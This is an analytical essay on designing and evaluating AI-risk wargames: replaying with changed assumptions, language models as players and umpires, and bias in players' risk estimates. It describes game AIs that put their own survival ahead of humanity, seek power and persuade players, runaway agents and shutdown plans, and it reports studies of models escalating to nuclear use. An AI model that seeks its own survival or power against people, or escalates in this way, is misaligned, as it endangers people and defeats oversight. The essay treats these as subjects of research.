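The pace of AI progress is fixed in advance, and the players decide what governments do as AI advances. In the session Steven Adler describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, AI abilities followed the speed given in AI 2027. Most runs end with superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, but this doesn't support the forecast, because the forecast set the pace.

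A dice roll at the start of the game sets the AI's goals. Adler, who played the AI, rolled a character that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The random draw is useful because the other players can't assume that the AI will betray them. But the designers chose the possible goals and their probabilities, so the share of runs in which the AI turns on people depends on those choices.

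One player's report of two sessions suggests that a single assumption can change who wins. In the first session, the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent government, the others behaved as the players expected them to, and the AIs won easily.

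The player attributed this to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and could fall back on winning the race, so China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. When China proposed the pause, it had little to offer a country that was ahead and didn't fear losing control of AI. China couldn't even persuade trading partners such as Brazil to support the pause, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

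Together, the two sessions suggest that a pause may depend on whether the leading country wants it. If so, this would matter to anyone deciding which government to persuade. A report on either session alone would have been misleading, because an organiser might have concluded from the first that a determined government can secure a pause, and from the second that it can't.

But this is an anecdote about two sessions, which may also have differed in other ways, such as the draw of the AI's goals. If half of all draws produced a dangerous AI (an invented figure), two sessions would differ on this half the time. In the second session the AI sought power and was very persuasive, and the player wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive. One of the organisers also thought that China could have pressed harder for an early deal, though it had little time because the scenario began only about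 nine months before superintelligence. An earlier start, a bolder Chinese team or a less persuasive AI might each have changed the ending.

Outsiders will struggle to check such possibilities without the rules. When the project asked for help with an online version in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a volunteer asked for a write-up of the exercise because the public summary contained so little about its mechanics. Publishing the possible AI goals, their odds and a few typical rulings would let critics change them and run the exercise themselves.

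### What designers learn by writing the rules

Designers can learn from a game while developing it, before anyone plays it. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents lessons from developing and playing a game about how AGI could affect relations between states. Tsunami models the decisions of national leaders who are bringing AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural challenges. Some of the lessons are about how countries might behave, and others are about designing games on similar policy problems.

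RAND is right to separate these two kinds of lesson, because they need different support. The lesson that a country falling behind may threaten its neighbour is a claim about the world, and it could be an artificial outcome of the game. The designers' inability to write a rule for how fast AGI raises economic output shows a gap in their knowledge, however the players behave.

Designers of these games have to settle many such points, including how soon an army can use a new AI system, whether people who lose their jobs blame the government, the companies or a foreign country, and whether a state can hide how advanced its AI is. They can't leave these questions vague, as they could in an essay, because somebody will make a move that depends on the answer. The points on which the designers had to guess make a good research agenda and a first draft of the list that the next test requires.

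### Changing one assumption and playing again

The test for artificial outcomes is to change an assumption, replay the game and see which conclusions survive.

1. **List the assumptions.** The list should cover the rules, the roles, the options, the starting position and any ruling that the umpire made more than once. Beside each, the organiser writes down the conclusions that might depend on it.
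2. **Choose one.** The best choice is doubtful and closely tied to an important conclusion.
3. **Change it against the conclusion.** If the conclusion is that treaties fail, the new version should make treaties easier to verify, within limits that a reasonable expert would defend.
4. **Recalculate first.** Some rules affect only the ending, such as the roll for whether an AI is safe. The organiser can apply new odds to the old records before recruiting anyone. This doesn't show how players would have behaved if they had known the new odds.
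5. **Replay with new groups.** Everything else stays the same, and ideally the organiser assigns groups to the old and new versions at random.
6. **Report every conclusion,** including those that failed.

In an example with invented numbers, an organiser runs a game about two AI companies and their governments. Everyone knows the game will end after the sixth turn. The draft report concludes that the leading company won't wait for safety tests, that the trailing company will try to sabotage it, and that governments don't get test results in time to act on them.

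A critic points out that the leading company has no reason to wait on the sixth turn because it is the last. The organiser therefore writes a second version in which the game may continue for up to four more turns and players don't know when it will stop. The organiser then randomly assigns 40 new groups, 20 to each version.

| Conclusion | Known ending | Unknown ending |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company deployed without waiting for tests | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
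| The company behind attempted sabotage | 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| The government got the test results too late | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The first conclusion was largely artificial. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 18 against nine only about six times in a thousand, so the known ending probably caused much of the haste. But nine leading companies still didn't wait, so the subject still belongs in the report. The report could say that companies often deployed without waiting and that a fixed deadline made this much more common. That might be the more useful finding, since real companies also have deadlines, such as a product launch or the date when their money runs out.

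The conclusion about sabotage held after this change, but 40 games are too few to show that the ending had no effect on it. The true difference could still be about 30 percentage points. The test also did not examine the other assumptions about sabotage, such as how likely it was to succeed.

The conclusion about test results also held, and someone can check it outside the game by asking a real agency how long it would take to get the results.

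Testing every combination of assumptions quickly becomes impractical. Five assumptions with two settings each give 2^5, or 32, versions of the game. Changing one assumption at a time needs only six versions, including the original, but it can miss assumptions that matter only in combination. For example, a more persuasive AI might make no difference while governments cooperate but decide the outcome once they quarrel. It therefore helps to add one version in which all the doubtful assumptions are set against the main conclusion. If the conclusion still holds, the organiser can worry much less about those assumptions. If it doesn't, changing them one at a time can help to find out why.

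Most organisers of AI exercises can't recruit 40 groups, but they can recalculate the endings and ask someone who disagrees with them to write an alternative rule. A single replay with that rule can also refute a strong claim. For example, one run in which a pause holds disproves the claim that pauses always collapse, as long as the rule change is defensible. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to build their own games about AI futures and compare lessons. This would test many assumptions at once, provided that the new designers don't start by copying the old rules.

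## Using language models as players and umpires

An organiser who can't recruit 40 groups of players can have language models play 40 games overnight. The models can write the scenario, take the roles and rule on the moves. Each extra run costs very little, whereas a typical analytical wargame for the US government costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, according to CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*.

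Wargames with human players are usually run too few times for an organiser to estimate how often an outcome occurs or to test a hypothesis. Using language models as players removes that limit, but organisers can't tell from the extra runs whether the models behave like the people they stand in for.

### A thousand runs with the wrong player

Suppose that real officials would order a shutdown in 40% of crises involving a runaway AI agent, and that a model playing those officials orders one in 70%. The organiser sees only the model's results. If ten runs produce seven shutdowns, the 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 93%, which includes the true figure of 40%. If a thousand runs produce 700 shutdowns, the interval narrows to about 67% to 73%. The extra runs make the estimate more precise, but it is still 30 percentage points too high.

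Running a game many times with the same language model can give consistent results without revealing the model's bias. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, compare this to a butcher who rests a thumb on the scale. Weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a consistent weight that is always too high. Running the game with models from several companies can expose a bias that only some of them have. But if all the models learned from much the same books and websites, they may share the bias, and only a comparison with people or real events would show it.

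### The first studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries and told the models that the consequences were real. All five escalated. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), but most of the models occasionally turned to violence or nuclear weapons.

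*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) added a comparison with people by giving national security experts and models the same crisis between the United States and China. The models, which chose from lists of prepared options, were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario easily swayed them. They also failed to reflect differences in players' backgrounds. This is a serious defect when models stand in for officials, because a sponsor may want to know what would change if a cautious minister replaced a reckless one.

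Some newer models escalate more than people do, and others escalate less. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), six models and human participants chose actions in geopolitical crises over two rounds. People and models generally chose more severe actions in the second round. Gemini and Claude increased the severity most, ChatGPT stayed comparatively stable, and people were in between. An organiser therefore can't correct for "AI aggression" by subtracting the same amount from every model's severity.

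### Payne's nuclear crises

The study that drew the most attention was *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the one announced. The actions came from a list of 30, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

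*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Strategic threats, or threats to strike the enemy's homeland, occurred in 76%. The next table shows how often each model reached each level of the list.

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
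|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is based on only 14 appearances, with a game in which a model played a copy of itself counted as two. The first column may overstate how often models fired anything. Payne's list ranks a strategic threat above tactical use, so a model that went straight to the threat would count as having reached tactical use.

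Payne's software also caused occasional accidents by replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way, though the moves it had chosen were already extreme. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war.

Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, but Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the stakes in those scenarios may explain part of it. Human players of SIGNAL also used nuclear weapons more often when the last round counted.

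The models never used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing. Only about a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes led the other side to de-escalate.

Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) cautions that the scenarios were extreme, often involving a first strike or annihilation, and that Payne did not use the companies' top-tier models. Panda and Reddie make the more basic objection that wargaming is a way to study how people think, so games between models provide data only about models. League and Dawson agree about the data but think wargames can properly study machine decision-making too.

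In games about AI risk, whether to use a language model as a player depends on whose decision the sponsor wants to understand. Payne's games are poor evidence of what a president would do in a nuclear crisis, but better evidence of what might happen if the president's staff relied on one of these models for advice. Even then, a model may behave differently in a game than when giving real advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports a test of nine models in which several refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

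### Games in which the models held back

League and Dawson expected the models in their own games to escalate, and were surprised when the models avoided war in the first two versions. In the games, two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute that had become a military crisis. The models set their own aims and described their moves freely. In the first version, they held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, the designers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

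This suggests that the goal matters more than the weapons. But League and Dawson acknowledge in War on the Rocks that they ran each version only a few times. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, because Payne's models had goals and chose from a menu.

A language model also showed restraint in a NATO exercise, but for a different reason. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and the players had five turns covering about 24 hours.

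When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coastguard ships, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage and began covert underwater operations. It also made up a legal justification for the platform, and the attachés argued about how to rebut it. This is useful for exploration because NATO's lawyers can prepare for such a claim whether or not Russia would make it.

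The model was less convincing as a portrayal of Russia. The attachés and outside Russia specialists recognised the ambiguous, deniable pressure, but found the model too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or overreacted to an insult. Some participants also felt that it kept up the pressure regardless of what NATO did. The organisers' prompt penalised escalation and included no profile of Vladimir Putin's personality, which partly explains the model's caution. The game ran only once, and the specialists judged whether the behaviour was plausible, which is much easier than predicting it.

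A better prompt might add some of the missing volatility. In *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that this would be enough, because people are so strange that even a model that could mirror human decisions would miss much of what they do.

### Three explanations and a way to separate them

Panda and Reddie attribute the models' excessive escalation to their training text. Models learn about nuclear crises from writing that focuses on coercion and deterrence and contains comparatively little about how crises wind down. Wolfe also mentions training text, but as a reason why the model playing Russia was so measured. This explanation needs testing because it can be used to account for both too much escalation and too little.

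League and Dawson instead suspect the objectives, and an older experiment supports them. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) introduced Snow Globe, a system in which models play and umpire games in free text. They had models lead two invented countries that both claimed a province. A "dove" aimed to avoid war whatever the consequences, and a "hawk" put national aims first, even if that meant war. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 games between two doves, 4 of 20 between a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 between two hawks.

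The gap between one and 14 is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The goals caused it, in a game that had no menu of actions. Hogan and Brennen still warn against putting much trust in the raw probabilities.

The third explanation is that a menu that includes nuclear strikes may suggest them to a player who would not have thought of them. Of Payne's 30 options, 21 ranked as more aggressive than returning to the starting position. The Snow Globe games show that models can go to war without a menu, but they don't show whether a menu makes war more likely.

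Small changes in presentation also affect the models' choices. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a game about Greenland, all eight models escalated more when primed to think about coercion. Framing the dispute in terms of norms reduced escalation. Some of Touchent's models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, with everything else unchanged.

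An experiment could vary all three suspected causes at once:

1. **Objective.** Red either sets its own aims or must settle the dispute on its own terms.
2. **Moves.** Players either choose from a menu or write whatever they like.
3. **Training text.** Comparing different companies' models would not isolate this, because they differ in many other ways. The researchers could instead take one model that they are free to modify and train one copy further on writing about coercion and another on an equal amount about negotiated settlements. A third copy stays as it was.

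This makes 12 versions of the game (2 × 2 × 3). Playing each version 100 times would give 600 games with a menu and 600 without one, enough to measure the menu's average effect to within about six percentage points if the games were independent. The researchers should spread the games over perhaps ten wordings of the scenario, because rewording a prompt can change what models decide, as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work. The umpire and the weapons stay the same throughout, accidents are turned off, and nobody knows which turn is last. A menu records a nuclear strike automatically, but free text doesn't, so the researchers need to write down beforehand what counts as one.

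If Red's goal raises escalation in all three copies, with and without a menu, League and Dawson are right about objectives. If escalation differs between the copies whatever the goal, training text matters. The causes may also interact. For example, an aggressive goal might lead to nuclear use only when a menu offers it, which would matter to anyone building an AI adviser that gives leaders a list of options.

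The 1,200 games would still explain only how models behave. To learn whether people respond to the goal in the same way, the researchers would also need human groups to play at least two of the versions.

### Models as umpires

A model umpire can rule on a move in seconds and doesn't get tired. Some seminars at the US Army War College tried using model umpires in the 2026 academic year to speed up their games, according to War Room (2026), the college's online journal.

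Snow Globe, an early attempt to use language models in wargames, gives its umpire both sides' plans and tells it to combine them into a story of what happens next. Real crises also include events no leader ordered, such as riots, and Hogan and Brennen found that the umpire added such events when the prompt included "Include unexpected consequences". When the umpire did badly, it usually repeated itself from one turn to the next or invented plans the players had never made.

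Hogan and Brennen also used Snow Globe to play HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about responding to an AI incident. Players draw a random incident and then a series of injects, and explain how they would respond to each. A small group of people needs 20 minutes or more, while the model finished in under a minute. Its answers covered institutional and human problems as well as technical ones. But a single model played the whole group, so the exercise could not reveal the coordination failures that undermine many incident plans, such as a lawyer delaying an engineer or two people each assuming that the other had called the regulator.

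*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, made it clearer how much the umpire matters. It uses an exercise about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, with roles such as the AI company, investigators and a regulator. Epstein took 378 actions from nine scripted games and had AI umpires, running on Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, set the difficulty of each one. A die roll then decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein reran the umpires with the same die rolls.

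A second run changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when the umpire could only adjust a number from the rulebook, and 14% to 16% when it set the number itself. The games averaged 42 actions, so a second run changed one to three outcomes per game under the rulebook and about six without it. Switching from one company's model to the other's raised the share of changed outcomes by only about three percentage points, and nine games are too few to confirm even that.

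Totals can hide this instability. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only eight, because 24 reversals were in one direction and 16 in the other. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and every repeat run changed how often that finding appeared. The players followed a script, so they couldn't react to a changed outcome, but in a live game one different ruling on the third turn could change the rest of the game.

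Epstein measured only whether each umpire's rulings were consistent, so a model that consistently overrates cyberattacks would score very well. Still, an organiser can act on the results by giving the model written rules, running it twice and reporting how many rulings each conclusion depends on.

### The demand for a safety case

In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin and Riedl (2026) argue that open-ended games with models are dangerous because the same kind of text determines both what a player attempts and what then becomes true in the game. They name five failure modes. The examples in the table are invented.

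| Failure mode | How it might look in an exercise on AI risk |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | An agency that has already chosen a policy cites the game as independent support for it |
| Adjudication opacity | Nobody can find out why the umpire ruled that isolating a data centre had failed |
| Role collapse | The models playing Beijing and an American AI company both start to reason like the same policy analyst |
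| Escalation through adjudication | Both governments choose restraint, but the umpire's story includes an incident that starts a war |
| Failure of strategic imagination | A thousand runs repeat familiar plans, and none contains the attack that would have worked |

One of the Snow Globe games between two doves ended in armed conflict. Someone would have to read the record to learn whether a player or the umpire started the conflict.

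Matlin and Riedl argue that no game with language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it is auditable if outsiders can check it. Good scores on ordinary benchmarks would not be enough. For now, they would use open-ended wargames to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions, though a game that exposes no failures would not count as a safety case.

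The demand is reasonable when a conclusion depends on the model having behaved like a person or on the umpire having ruled correctly. It seems too strict for an idea that someone can check outside the game. If a model playing an attacker points out that an agency's emergency contact list is stored on the network under attack, the agency should move the list, and it doesn't need a safety case to do so. But failure of strategic imagination is also a problem for exploration, because a long list of ideas from a model can look complete when it isn't.

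### Uses that suit exploration now

| Task | Is it suitable now? | What the organiser should do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting scenarios and injects | Yes | Have a specialist look for missing parties and invented facts |
| Trying out an exercise before people play it | Yes | Fix confusing instructions, and don't report the results as findings |
| Playing an opponent against human players | Yes, to produce dilemmas | Publish the prompt, and check the dilemmas outside the game |
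| Ruling on moves | Yes, with written rules and a person who can overrule | Rerun the rulings, and record every overruling |
| Standing in for officials | Only to suggest what they might do | Keep frequencies out of the report |
| Testing an AI agent that will advise or act | Yes, because the model is the subject | Test the version that people will use, with the same tools and instructions |

CSIS sees easily produced scenarios as a remedy for designers' habit of picking the worst case, which makes every game lead to war. Models could write a series of scenarios with different starting conditions, but the drafts need careful checking. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), models wrote 135 formal descriptions of games. Of these, 134 passed a mechanical check, but only 28 exactly matched the reference version. The models tended to add features that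 the games didn't have. For open-ended situations, most models left out things that should have been there, so a scenario can read well and still lack, for example, the regulator.

Language models stand in for people in every wargaming task except testing AI agents. The CIA (2025) has published a case for using AI-enabled wargames to let intelligence officers practise working with AI when mistakes in real work would do too much harm. An agency planning to use an AI adviser in a crisis could have its officials play with and without the adviser to see whether they overlook different things.

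### What a forecast would need

Using language models to predict human decisions requires evidence that the models decide as real people do, and hardly anyone has collected it. One attempt is *GPS-Bench* (2026), in which AI agents acted out seven scenarios of failed governance. A model then read the transcripts to identify the step that had gone wrong. It chose the same step as the researchers in four of the seven scenarios when the same model did the acting and the reading, and in five when one model acted and another read. With so few scenarios, even five matches out of seven are compatible with a true rate of agreement anywhere from about 29% to 96%.

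Anyone who wants to forecast with models would have to do at least the following:

- **Test on decisions that the model can't have read about.** Green could disguise an old dispute from students, but a model may have read a dozen accounts of it. The test cases should be decisions that people made after the model's training data ended, or have yet to make.
- **Have people play the same game.** If officials and models respond differently to the same briefing, the organiser learns where the models go wrong. If they respond alike, both could still differ from real leaders, so this can't replace the test on real decisions.
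- **Compare the forecasts with cheaper ones.** Asking the same model directly for a probability takes seconds, and a thousand-game simulation should have to beat it.
- **Vary the model, the wording and the umpire.** If three models give 20%, 45% and 70%, the report should show all three. An interval from the runs of one model leaves out most of the uncertainty.
- **Repeat the tests when the model changes.** A company can replace a model within months, and good results for the old version don't carry over automatically.

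*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) has a useful format for recording such work. It presents its simulation of companies, funders and regulators with evidence on whether the data are sound, the concept makes sense, the software does what its designers intended, and the results hold up under changes such as using a different model.

Language models, like role-play, could be tested on ordinary disputes over AI. Good results would justify using the models to forecast similar disputes, but not an AI catastrophe, because there are no past decisions of that kind to test them on.

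## Checking the results and using them in a risk assessment

After an exercise, the sponsor has a report, some strong impressions and usually a list of recommendations. Before acting on them, the sponsor needs to check which findings could have come from faults in the exercise. Each remaining finding then needs someone responsible for it and a deadline, or people will probably forget it.

### A checklist for a finished exercise

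Staff at the Naval War College and CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, listed how each part of a wargame could fail. In *Wargame Pathologies*, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) call a game healthy if it meets its objectives, provided that a game could meet them, but they admit that a healthy game can still do harm.

*Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes a working group of experienced wargamers. Half the group listed the features of games that had helped decision-makers, while the other half worked out how to design a game that would deceive them. The group reasoned that a game that looks sound but leads to a bad decision is more dangerous than a useless one.

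The table combines faults from both lists with signs that a reviewer can look for.

| Stage | Fault | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | A game can't answer the question | The sponsor wanted a cost, a technical fact or a probability |
| Aims | The organisers settled the outcome beforehand | Nothing the players could do would have made the plan fail |
| Scenario | An important party or option is missing | Players kept asking for something that the organisers had ruled out |
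| Scenario | The story stops too early | Play ended before the main decisions had any consequences |
| Play | A model or rule contains a hidden assumption | The umpires can't explain a surprising result |
| Play | Umpires improvised without keeping a record | The report gives an outcome but not the ruling behind it |
| Play | Players lacked information that real officials would have | They asked why a move had failed, and nobody could tell them |
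| Analysis | The report presents opinions as events | It says the game "demonstrated" something, but the notes contain only discussion |
| Analysis | The first summary became the only analysis | The conclusions appeared the same day and never changed |
| Analysis | Awkward findings disappeared | The notes contain failures that the report leaves out |
| Audience | Players performed for someone | They became more cautious when a senior official or a competitor came in |
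| Audience | The expected readers limited the discussion | An obvious topic is absent, and nobody explains why |

An assumption built into a game can go unnoticed for years. In an essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint, Rubel describes a computer model in which American aircraft were only 25% effective at night. A programmer had apparently set that figure before pilots had night-vision goggles. The staff discovered the figure only because players commanding the aircraft kept complaining about the results. In an AI exercise, a table of AI capabilities could be out of date within months, and players may know too little about the systems to complain.

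Rubel also warns about jumps in time, which organisers use to reach the last phase within the time available. Each jump assumes many decisions that the players never made. If an organiser skips six months to the arrival of AGI, the organiser has decided how the government spent those months, so the report can't present any wasted time as the players' failure.

A reviewer should start with the most expensive recommendation and trace it back, as Rubel advises, to the moves and rulings behind it, rather than just count the faults. For example, if the umpire made cyberattacks too easy, the game may not support a recommendation to rebuild an agency's network.

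The working group lists the sponsor's acceptance as one mark of a valid game. This is a poor test, because a sponsor who dislikes the results can reject a sound game. Acceptance fits better with what Downes-Martin and colleagues call utility, which requires people to act on a game in a way that has an observable effect. They note that utility can be negative, as it would be if an agency abandoned a good plan because of a bad game.

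### Pressure from superiors, players and sponsors

Many of these faults begin when someone important asks for a change. *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) compares the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor to the witches in *Macbeth*, whose advice leads the hero to ruin. These groups are rarely experts in game design, and they often have a stake in the result.

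He borrows three risk factors that appear in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The people involved think they already know the answer, they are under career pressure, and nobody expects an experiment in their field to be exactly repeatable. All three could easily apply when an AI company holds an exercise on its own shutdown plan.

Downes-Martin saw a game director's superior and a member of the sponsor's staff force changes in the middle of a major game. The game lost information the sponsor needed, and nobody could relate events before the changes to events after them. In another game, a retired three-star officer redesigned the exercise while playing in it. A director can object to such a change but, if ordered to go ahead, should record the change, who asked for it and its likely effects. A reviewer can therefore ask for a list of changes made during play, and should be suspicious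 if a large exercise doesn't have one.

Much of the trouble starts earlier, when the director misunderstands what the sponsor wants. A sponsor's staff once told Downes-Martin what their boss's top priority was. He insisted on meeting the boss, who flatly contradicted them. He recommends asking a sponsor four questions in person:

1. What do you want?
2. Why do you want it?
3. Why don't you have it?
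4. When are you leaving this job?

The third question brings out earlier attempts and political obstacles. An AI company's head of safety might answer that there is no shutdown plan because the sales department won't agree on who can order a shutdown. The company may then need a decision from its chief executive more than an exercise. The fourth question matters because a successor may not be interested in the results.

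Defence officials raised similar concerns with the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. According to GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), the officials said that people who run games for their own organisation may avoid results that would embarrass it, while contractors have a financial reason to please the sponsor. One military command suspected that an aerospace contractor had used a game to promote systems it was selling. Some providers are better protected from these pressures. Federally funded research centres can refuse work that would compromise their objectivity, and the Naval War College's gaming staff don't report to the sponsors of their games.

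This evidence records officials' worries and doesn't measure how many games are biased. The audit's findings on quality control are firmer. GAO identified ten sets of quality guidelines in use across the department, with 13 principles in common. But it found that none of the five military services had standard education or qualifications for the people who run wargames, and that staff had trouble getting data from other organisations' games. The department agreed with all ten of the audit's recommendations. But good guidelines don't show that the games improve decisions. Pentagon leaders set out to revive wargaming in 2015, and about five years later a writer in War on the Rocks said that nobody yet knew whether the department's games were working.

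The working group's most useful proposal for AI exercises is probably an independent board that can reject assumptions before play. Downes-Martin and colleagues also propose that sponsors play the opposing side, and that they neither lead the team defending their own plan nor umpire. A sponsor who has to attack the plan may discover its weaknesses firsthand.

Their advice to fit the game to the sponsor's preconceptions as far as possible is more doubtful. If the sponsor firmly believes that a safeguard works, a game that fits that belief may never test it. Following the advice might still make unwelcome findings easier to accept, and they add that preconceptions must not drive the design.

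### Why playing through a crisis makes it seem likelier

Even an honest and well-run exercise can distort players' estimates of risk. A broad event is always at least as likely as any one detailed scenario in which it happens, but people often judge the detailed scenario to be more likely.

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, reports a survey of 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the broad event and 0.47% for the detailed one. The invasion made the suspension easier to explain, so the analysts judged the combination more than three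 times as likely. AI scenarios produce the same effect because designers add details to make each step believable.

Dividing a risk into parts can also raise its total estimated probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students for the probability that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%, so the separate estimates for all causes added up to 126%. An organiser who runs games on five AI catastrophes and adds up the players' estimates could get an inflated total in the same way.

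People also give too little weight to what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. People gave "all other problems" a probability of 7.8%. When the researchers removed several branches, that category should have risen to 46.8%, but people gave it only 14%. Players who have spent a day on a cyberattack may similarly underestimate the probability of AI failures that the exercise left out.

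Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and they tended to expect the result they had imagined. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked some householders to imagine themselves using cable television and told others about its benefits. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 20% of the second, so imagining something can also change what people do.

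The effect can reverse when an event is hard to picture. Sherman and colleagues (1985) described an invented disease to students, and those who tried to imagine having its vague, unfamiliar symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. An exercise might therefore make a sudden AI cyberattack seem more likely and a gradual loss of human influence seem less likely, whatever the real odds.

These experiments took minutes and mostly involved students or householders, so they don't show how large the effect would be after a day-long wargame. A closer comparison comes from *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. Experts who worked through detailed scenarios about the future of Canada then gave probabilities that added up to well over 100%. Open-minded experts, who otherwise forecast better, were especially prone to this error.

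The organiser can check for this by having players privately write down probabilities for both the broad risk and the specific path in the scenario, once before they see the scenario and again after play. Asking how many cases out of 100, instead of what percentage, may also help. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 65% of people rated a combination as more common than one of its parts when they gave percentages, but only 25% did when they gave the number of people out of 100.

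Suppose that before play, the median player expects a serious loss-of-control incident in 10 of 100 possible futures, and an incident of this kind that begins with a cyberattack in 2 of them. After play, the estimates are 12 and 15. These cannot both be right, because the first estimate includes every incident that begins with a cyberattack. The game's story has clearly affected the players' judgement.

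A rise in the estimates may be justified, because players may have learned something. The organiser can ask each player what new fact about the world changed their mind. A player might say that the agency has no legal power to order a shutdown, which is a good reason if a lawyer confirms it. How quickly the agent spread is a bad reason, because the designer chose the speed. If players can give only reasons that come from the designer's choices, it is better to use the estimates from before play. Asking the players again a month later can show how much of the change lasts.

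### Writing only what the evidence supports

Weuve and colleagues single out "the game validated the concept" as a bad conclusion, because games raise issues rather than provide proven lessons. The wargame designer Phillip Pournelle similarly said at a panel that a single well-designed game predicts "a" future, not "the" future (Seapower, 2023).

The first two overclaims below are invented. The third is from Axios' report on Intelligence Rising.

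| Overclaim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "The exercise validated the agency's shutdown plan" | "Players carried out the plan in four runs without finding a serious failure. Four runs would miss a failure that arises in half of all runs about 6% of the time." |
| "There is a 70% chance that an AI crisis would get out of control" | "Players failed to contain the agent in seven of ten runs. Every run began with the agent already loose, and the umpire decided how fast it spread." |
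| The game "validates" alarm that competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe AI | "In a game that rewarded research progress, companies usually left safety until late." |

The corrected sentences keep the number of runs and the organisers' choices next to the result, because busy readers may read only the summary and miss a list of limitations at the back. Becca Wasser, who ran the gaming laboratory at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, advises always pairing game results with additional research (Gordon, 2023, *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*). A good report therefore also includes a description of the research needed.

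### From one failure to a changed plan

For example, one Robot Insurgency group warned about compromised phone and data networks. A hypothetical agency that took this warning seriously could proceed as follows.

The agency would begin with its risk register, a list of risks that usually gives each one a likelihood, an impact and an owner. The entry might read: "If AI agents disable ordinary networks, we can't tell cloud companies to isolate their data centres." The entry should also say that one group in four raised the problem, but the agency shouldn't record that 25% as the likelihood of the failure.

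Engineers can then check whether the agency's emergency line uses the same equipment as the public network. If it does, the weakness exists regardless of how likely an AI attack is. The agency can leave the likelihood of the attack blank until forecasters have considered it.

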